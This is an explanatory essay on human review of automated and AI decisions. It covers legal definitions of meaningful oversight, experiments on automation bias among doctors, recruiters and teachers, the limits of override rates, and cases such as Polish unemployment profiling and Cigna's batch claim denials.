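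California's privacy regulator has written a more precise definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A system is exempt on the grounds of human involvement only if the person involved knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use covered systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

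The last condition connects the two elements. A Californian reviewer would not qualify if she analysed a file but then had to follow the software, or if she had a veto but used it without analysing anything. Fay and Dot would both fail. Bea might still pass, since she analyses the file and has the authority to act on her analysis, and the definition does not require her to use that authority.

California also uses human review as a remedy. People can normally opt out of significant decisions made about them by a covered system, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. This appeal resembles the human intervention that the GDPR requires after some automated decisions. The appeal helps only people who know they have a reason to complain and have the time to do it.

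| Text | Authority to change the decision | Real consideration of the case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guidelines on Article 22 | Required | Required, with all relevant data |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not enough if the lender draws strongly on a score | Judged indirectly, by reliance on the score |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Not enough without evidence of a real review | Required, and the company must show it |
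| AI Act, Article 14 | Required as a feature of the system | Made possible, but required only for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Required of the person assigned | Supported by competence and training |
| UK Act, section 80 | Not mentioned | Implied by "meaningful", but not defined |
| California's rules | Required | Required |

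## Approving each decision: do reviewers notice errors in experiments?

An inspector can test whether a reviewer notices errors by slipping faulty drafts into the queue. Researchers have run larger experiments of this kind with doctors, recruiters, bankers and teachers. Participants were free to reject the software's output, so a lack of power can't explain any wrong outputs they accepted.

The obvious measure is the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject or change. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent, so we also need to know how often reviewers reject correct outputs. A low detection rate also does not show whether a reviewer overlooked the errors, as Dot did in the five claim files, or noticed them and approved the drafts anyway, as Bea did.

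### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that radiologists missed cancers on mammograms after software gave them flawed recommendations, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*. Doctors now also consult language models, which can generate fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

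The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those with some faulty advice. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time, and the second group's 76.1 per cent. The second group received faulty advice on only three of the six patients, so its losses on those three were probably larger than the average differences. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

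No group in this trial worked without AI, so we can't tell whether faulty advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide that comparison. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each (736 answers in all). The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Chanda and colleagues didn't plant any errors because CORA made enough on its own.

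Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the published counts imply very different results depending on whether CORA was right:

| | CORA was right (644 answers) | CORA was wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor was right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

Doctors therefore did worse with wrong advice than with none. They gave up 17 of the 48 right answers they had reached alone. They kept their right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no such support.

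Taking the sources seriously was reasonable, since CORA was right much more often when doctors judged a source supportive. However, some doctors may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

Reviewers sometimes do better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and in 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the error. The roughly comparable figure for CORA is 17 in 92, or about one in five. The pathologists' model was also wrong much less often, so wrong advice worsened 0.2 per cent of all their assessments, compared with 2.3 per cent of the dermatologists' answers.

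### Recruiters and biased recommendations

A doctor can in principle recognise a wrong diagnosis from a single patient's case, but bias in a hiring system is harder to detect because each recommendation may be defensible on its own.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants in the United States, who were not professional recruiters, to shortlist candidates for various jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships suggested that two were White and two belonged to another racial group. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group they favoured.

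In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were as follows:

| AI's recommendations | Predicted chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
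| Recommend only the other group | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They reduced the bias only when it was total, and then by only about 10 to 15 percentage points. Their hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Calling any one of these choices a mistake would be harsh, because a recommendation is a reasonable way to decide between equally good candidates. A participant who filled only four jobs also had little chance of seeing a pattern. This is a failure of receptivity, but correcting it would require someone to compare many decisions rather than read each CV more carefully.

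Gaudeul (European Commission Joint Research Centre), Arrigoni and colleagues studied what happens when reviewers know about the bias. Their paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well.

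Gaudeul and colleagues had one group of professionals decide without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either one closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

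The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The generic AI led professionals to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italian applicants.

The third group made their choices even though they knew why they should be cautious. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants, like Bea, put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

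### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, an effect called *anchoring*. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to revise the mark. Silicon Canals describes a version in which work worth eight was marked five, and the screen showed the 1,339 teachers everything they needed to spot the error.

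A teacher who starts from a grade of five might stop at six or seven. If the five makes the student's correct answers look less impressive to her, anchoring has weakened her receptivity. If she sees that the work deserves an eight but feels that a small correction is enough, anchoring has weakened her reactivity.

Goulas and colleagues told some teachers that a mark came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Anchoring can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same mark.

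Deference to a presumed expert might explain why a teacher leaves a wrong mark unchanged. She may notice that the marks add up to eight but suppose that the AI has spotted something she missed. Her receptivity has then failed, because she no longer sees a sufficient reason to change the mark. If she is still sure that the mark is wrong but feels it would be presumptuous to overrule an expert, her reactivity has failed. The label may also have made some teachers check less carefully, which would be another failure of receptivity.

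Another cause is that people save their attention for where they think they need it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explains over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military by how people divide limited attention. Suppose a draft ruling takes five minutes to check and one in fifty is wrong. A referee would then spend more than four hours checking for every error she could find. Spending those hours on something else may be sensible, but she can't respond to a missing letter if she never looks for it. This reduces her receptivity, though not her willingness to act on the errors she notices.

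Workload makes this worse, because people are especially likely to skip checks when they already have a lot to think about. Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to match the pressure on real recruiters. Workload can also weaken reactivity. A referee who finds a mistake at 4:55 p.m. may approve the draft anyway if correcting it would take an hour.

AI agents give reviewers more to check, because a small early mistake can spread through an agent's later actions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) examine oversight of agents through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They discuss auditing an agent's work afterwards, watching it in real time and steering it as it goes. Fieldwork can show how people divide these tasks, but it can't measure what share of errors they catch unless someone already knows where all the errors are.

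More time would help a referee who didn't look, but would do little for a teacher who looked and gave way. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to ask reviewers what they noticed as well as record what they approved. Even then, reviewers may not know what influenced them. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants called the AI's recommendations poor, but were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group.

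### Remedies

An AI's output can't anchor a reviewer's first judgement if she makes it before seeing the output. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study worked this way, but when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned about a third of their initially correct answers. They might have done even worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but no group in the study did.

Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. Doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but they did not reliably do better than the AI alone. A Nevada referee who adopted the remedy, deciding each appeal before opening the draft, would lose much of the time that the software is supposed to save.

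Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers notice an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. CORA's sources had a similar effect when they seemed to support a wrong answer. Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them.

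An explanation is most useful when it is easier to check than the decision itself. If a draft ruling says that no dismissal letter exists and lists every document in the file, the referee can look for the letter in the list. If the draft gives only plausible reasons for denying the claim, those reasons may make her more confident in the denial without helping her check it.

Training has not been enough either. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from faulty advice, although they might have done worse without it. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. People taking this test sort words and pictures quickly, and their reaction times indicate which racial groups they associate with high status. Taking the test beforehand appeared to raise the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes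 by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

An office could also plant errors in its reviewers' ordinary work and tell them which ones they missed. If one draft in fifty is wrong, adding two faulty drafts to every fifty would triple the number of errors to find and give reviewers a better reason to look. Telling them what they missed would also provide the feedback that the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they lacked. But reviewers would spend time on invented cases, and they might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. None of these experiments measured how much planted errors would help.

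### Rejecting right outputs

Reviewers can also do harm by changing outputs that were right. When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind attributes this to reviewers wanting to contribute something, underestimating how accurate the AI is, and trusting human judgement more.

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Using their own judgement, they were right 608 times, but they would have been right 644 times if they had accepted every answer from CORA. They rejected some of CORA's errors, but they also rejected its answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and it had been right.

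Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

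We can work out how many right outputs a reviewer can afford to reject. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* her error detection rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that she turns into wrong ones. If she corrects every error she detects, and all mistakes are equally bad, she reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a reviewer detects 60 per cent of errors. If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she helps as long as she spoils fewer than about 6.7 per cent of the right outputs. If the software improves until it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. So a reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can go from helping to doing harm because the software has improved.

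Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer who is good at finding errors can still fall short of synergy if she rejects too many correct outputs.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that human oversight made people more willing to use automated advice but might reduce the accuracy of decisions. Adding a reviewer could still be an improvement if people would otherwise refuse to use the software and make even more mistakes without it.

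### Committing in advance to defer

In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people should sometimes give up the power to override an AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human oversight of AI requires people to be good at overseeing it.
2. People who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
3. They therefore follow the AI's advice less in exactly the cases where it would help them most.
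4. Someone who recognises this limitation should commit in advance to follow the AI, much as Odysseus arranged to be tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.
5. If she doesn't commit herself, other people may make the commitment for her.

A referee might decide twenty difficult appeals that all look easy to her. She would get ten right by herself, while the software would get sixteen right. Because the cases look easy, she trusts her own view whenever she disagrees with the software's draft, and so ends up with ten correct rulings instead of sixteen. Telling her to rely on the software only in difficult cases won't help, because she doesn't know which cases those are.

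Other research makes the second step plausible. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They found a gap between how well people did and how well they could judge their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI when they should.

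CORA's results also support Himmelreich. In 75 cases, the doctors saw no source that supported CORA's answer, and only one of the two answers, the doctor's first or CORA's, was right. Always accepting CORA's answer would have made the doctors right in 50 of these cases. They chose for themselves when to switch, and ended up right in 40. They were very good at resisting CORA's wrong answers, but they also resisted too many of its right ones.

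One reply is that a commitment to defer is only as good as the evidence about the system. CORA did well on multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests, but a version built on Llama 4 answered only 62.2 per cent correctly when Chanda and colleagues gave it open-ended questions from recent case reports. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital that committed itself because of the first result might keep deferring after the cases had changed. Odysseus knew roughly when the danger would be over, and his crew could then untie him. An office would likewise need to say when its commitment ends and have somebody test the software in the meantime.

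Deference would also pass on any bias in full. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study followed the most biased recommendations for high-status jobs about 90 per cent of the time, and a commitment to defer would have raised this to 100 per cent. Himmelreich could fairly answer that a safeguard that removes only a tenth of the bias does little, and that auditors could find the bias by comparing many decisions. But people would still be overseeing the system through those audits.

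In-Mind rejects removing people altogether, because a team that always follows the AI can never do better than the AI alone. It suggests that the AI decide some cases itself and send a reviewer the cases where it is uncertain or where she tends to do well. This proposal accepts part of Himmelreich's argument, since the reviewer no longer judges for herself when to rely on the AI. The proposal also depends on the AI correctly estimating when it is likely to be wrong, and the reviewer would never see the errors it made with high confidence.

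*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) objects on grounds of human dignity, not accuracy. It argues that a moral agent must own the decision when someone's life or liberty is at stake, and that letting a machine decide would be unjust even if human experts agreed with the result. A judge who promised to follow every bail recommendation could take responsibility for the promise, but would not have considered whether a particular defendant should go free. The objection is weaker in a dispute over a parking fine, where many people would gladly give up a human decision for a more accurate one.

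## Rubber-stamp approval and the record of deployed systems

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how many a reviewer catches. A benefits office or an insurer usually doesn't know which of its software's outputs are wrong. It has a log of what its reviewers approved and refused, and managers and regulators often try to judge from it whether the reviews are useful.

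### Approval that would have come anyway

A reviewer is rubber-stamping if she would approve a case whatever its merits. To test for this, we keep how she works the same, including her workload and what she can see on her screen, and change the case so that she has sufficient reason to refuse. If she would still approve, she is rubber-stamping. Dot, who missed every fault in her five claim files, and Bea, who noticed the faults and signed anyway, were both rubber-stamping.

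Many reviewers check some aspects of a case and rubber-stamp the rest. A referee might refuse any draft with the wrong claimant's name but never look at the legal reasoning. Her signature is some evidence that the name is right, but no evidence that the legal reasoning is sound.

Someone who checks a good system's drafts and approves every one is not rubber-stamping, because she would have refused a wrong one. The same is true of the careful manager who received only sound expense claims.

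If careful audits find only one error in 10,000 drafts, a referee can reasonably rubber-stamp them, signing without reading. She would start reading again if the audits found more errors, so she responds to reasons for distrusting the software. But nothing in a claimant's file could change her decision about him. Her signature adds nothing to the audits, and the office would mislead him if it told him that a referee had considered his case.

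An inspector can sometimes detect rubber-stamping without knowing which outputs are wrong. If a reviewer approved a thirty-page file after four seconds, she did not read it. A longer time doesn't prove that she did, since she may have left the file open while doing something else. The inspector could also have her decide a random sample of cases before she sees the software's drafts. If she disagrees with the software in one case in ten when she decides first, but rejects only one draft in 200 when she sees it first, the drafts are influencing her. This comparison doesn't show whether she or the software is right. Planting errors in the drafts does show whether she is right to approve them, but only for the kinds of error the inspector thinks of planting.

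### Why an override rate cannot settle the matter

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easy to calculate, and some regulators rely on it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites official guidance under which an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often.

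The attentive reviewer in the earlier example of four offices shows what is wrong with this. She received 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and refused 40 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. Her override rate was 5.9 per cent. A colleague who refuses 6 per cent of drafts at random has almost the same rate, but on average catches only three errors. Now suppose the software improves until only five drafts in 1,000 are wrong, while the first reviewer works exactly as before:

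| | Attentive reviewer, 50 wrong drafts | Random refusals, 50 wrong drafts | Attentive reviewer, 5 wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts refused | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| Right drafts refused | 19 | 57 | about 20 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 6% | about 2.4% |
| Error detection rate | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 68% | 5% | about 17% |

The attentive reviewer's override rate has fallen by more than half, although she is just as good at finding errors. A regulator who wanted the rate back at 5.9 per cent would be asking her to reject more drafts that are correct.

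As before, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's error detection rate and *f* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Her override rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Very different combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* give the same *r*, so nobody can calculate the detection rate from the override rate alone. But *d* can be no higher than *r* divided by *e*, because a reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs she overrides. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and she overrides 1 per cent of outputs, she catches at most a fifth of the errors.

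An auditor therefore needs to know how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, how many right outputs they reject and how many of their refusals take effect. Measuring the first three requires somebody competent to judge a sample of both approved and refused cases without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. The sample must be large. In the case where 50 drafts were wrong, the attentive reviewer approved 941 drafts, ten of them wrongly. An auditor who rechecked 100 of those approvals at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes.

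### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) describes how the software took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor then interviewed the person and chose the other sixteen answers from fixed lists. The software used a simple formula, not machine learning: each answer carried a hidden score, and the total determined the profile. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal.

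Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed. According to the labour ministry's figures, 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share of profiles changed at below 4 per cent. Nearly half the counsellors had used the option, so the low rate can't be entirely because they didn't know about it.

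*Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (GISWatch, 2019) reports an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their daily work. Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who had studied the system, writes in HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018) that the designers meant it only to advise, but that for many clerks the computer made the decision. His account draws on a report for Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people.

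The override rate also misses some of the counsellors' influence. They chose how to ask each question and which answer to tick, so they could steer the result without overriding it. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work had 22 options, but did not include homelessness. For homeless people, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some also made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These counsellors were responding to a fact that the software ignored, but the people they put in the third profile lost access to most help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that staff critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

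We can't calculate what share of errors the Polish counsellors caught, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If 5 per cent were wrong, a correction rate of 0.58 per cent would mean that they caught at most about 12 per cent of the errors, while a correction rate of 4 per cent would mean that they caught at most 80 per cent. It also isn't clear what "wrong" would mean. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur discovered from internal documents that the ministry had instead tuned the formula to divide the unemployed in the proportions 20, 60 and 20 per cent. A profile could therefore follow the formula and still not fit the person.

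The ministry defended the tool as objective and kept the formula secret because, it said, unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their answers. A court made it disclose the formula in 2016. According to Niklas, by early 2018 the government had admitted there were problems and was planning changes. Later that year the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because the rules on what personal data it could use were not in an act of parliament. The ruling did not depend on how rarely counsellors had disagreed with the software. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

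### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it sends the claim to a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials at once.

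One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

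Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment of routine claims, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that patients had already received the care, so the only question was who would pay. Cigna (2025) has also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials. He defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

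Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. But the software had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with Cigna's policy. A doctor who looked only at those items might catch a matching error, but her approval was a rubber stamp with respect to the patient's medical record, because nothing in it could have changed her mind.

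In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits and the remaining claims of half the named plaintiffs. He let others argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes his view that Cigna could not read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the patients had stated a valid case, before either side had proved its facts. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, shows that the parties were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its employees were still testifying.

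We don't know how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved automatically, so we can't calculate an override rate either. We can't learn much from appeals, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. At that rate, patients would have challenged only about one wrong denial in twenty, unless those with a good case were more likely to appeal.

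### Judges, police officers and child-welfare screeners

American judges who use risk scores have a very different record. In many places, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and the judge decides whether to release him. Green cites studies from several jurisdictions, published between 2006 and 2021, in which judges frequently detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

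These judges weren't rubber-stamping the recommendations, but the studies suggest that their overrides often added errors and bias of their own. A regulator who looked only at override rates might still have been pleased with the judges. According to Green, developers and managers of risk scores point to overrides as a safeguard.

It is hard to tell whether any particular override was a mistake. A judge may know something the score leaves out, and once she has detained a defendant, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Two defendants with the same score may also differ in ways that matter. A consistent racial difference is still a good reason to investigate the judges as well as the software.

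Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers accepted the software's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. If 20 matches in 100 were right, the officers would have accepted about 60, at least 40 of them wrong. The officers rejected some matches, so their approval was not automatic, but it was still poor evidence that the software had found the right person.

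The best-known contrary case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga and co-authors found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors, a finding Green accepts. The staff had the power to change outcomes, and they were also responsive to reasons, because their use of the override depended on whether the score was wrong.

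A call screener hears from the person making the report, so she has evidence that didn't come from the software, while a Cigna doctor who looked only at the codes had no such evidence. This difference may explain some of the screeners' success, though the two jobs differ in many other ways. Rejecting a wrong score doesn't guarantee a good decision about the family, and screeners who catch one kind of error may miss another.

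Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less than half as often when a person took part, which also suggests that reviewers in real offices can help.

### What makes approval routine

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind her colleagues, and the scorecard, as ProPublica describes it, did not count the wrongful denials she prevented. Signing denials in batches makes stopping even harder, because a doctor can deny fifty claims at once.

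Polish counsellors were short of time too. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes that December, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors sometimes skipped questions because they thought they already knew the answers.

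Counsellors also had to justify changing the software's profile, but not accepting it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type an explanation, which the ministry could inspect, and the screen reminded her that the system recorded every change. This gave even a conscientious counsellor a reason to accept a profile she mildly disagreed with.

Suppose a referee can approve a draft in five minutes, including the time to read the file, but needs fifteen more to justify a refusal. If she finds five wrong drafts in a day, refusing them takes an extra hour and a quarter, enough time to approve fifteen other drafts. Her manager sees the delay, but the claimants may never learn that her refusals spared them harm.

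An office has good reason to ask reviewers why they overrode its software, since judges' overrides show how much harm careless overrides can do. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals, which would make the demand less one-sided. A reviewer who didn't know which approvals she would have to explain would have some reason to read every file. But she might learn to paste in the same sentence every time, so someone would have to check her reasons against the files.

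Programmers face a similar problem when a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, asks permission before each command. Most commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, so a programmer who approves 98 per cent of them may still be checking carefully. But her approval is a safeguard only if she would stop the rare command that deletes her data. After two hundred harmless prompts in a day, she may click "allow" before reading the next one. If the agent asked only about commands that could do serious damage, she would have fewer prompts and more reason to read them, but the software would then have to recognise those commands.

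### Whether weak review makes bad systems acceptable

Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that most research suggests people can't reliably provide. Because policymakers assume that reviewers will catch the errors, they approve systems they would not trust to work alone. The faults remain, and when one hurts somebody, the blame falls on the official who signed off rather than on the agency's leaders or the company that sold the software.

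Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and that scores meant to improve sentences must change some of them. The court's reasoning does show that the judge wasn't rubber-stamping the score, but not that a judge who is influenced by a bad score will notice that it is bad.

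Green also describes how agencies can promote an algorithm's strengths, then cite human oversight when it is criticised. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. In *Iluzja kontroli*, Kaczmarczyk (2026) has since argued that under EU law, too, a human in the loop may serve only to legitimise a system and hide the lack of real control.

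One reply is that an unreliable check can still be worth having. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and rarely rejects a correct output will prevent some harm, and screeners in Allegheny County did catch many errors. Green could answer that the agency would never have adopted the software without the promise of review, so we should compare software with review to no software at all. That comparison might favour either side. Polish officials introduced profiling partly because they thought counsellors' own decisions were arbitrary, and they may have been right even though profiling was a bad replacement.

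His point about blame also doesn't apply to every reviewer. An official with no time to read and no say in the software's design deserves little blame for its errors. But a doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials without opening a record, knowing that patients will take her signature for a medical judgement, has chosen to do so. The executives are responsible for the process they designed, but she can also be responsible for what she signs.

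Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. This would remove the false reassurance he objects to, because an agency would have to produce something like an error detection rate instead of promising that a person will review the algorithm's output.

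However, the public body that gives the approval could itself become a rubber stamp. Poland's parliament voted for profiling in March 2014 without knowing that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce fixed proportions. The ministry later quietly changed those proportions, and estimated in its own documents that the change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Members of parliament could have rejected the whole scheme, but they could not respond to a fault the ministry had kept from them.

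## Monitoring a running system with the power to stop it

A monitor watches a system that keeps running while she thinks, such as a self-driving car or software that sends payments, whereas a referee can take as long as she needs to sign a draft ruling. The monitor may have full authority and a working stop button and still be unable to prevent a harm, because she has limited time to press it.

### The time budget

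To prevent a harm, a monitor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The system then needs time to stop. She succeeds only if

*N* + *U* + *D* + *A* + *S* < *T*,

where the first four letters stand for the time she takes to notice, understand, decide and act, *S* is the time the system takes to stop, and *T* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

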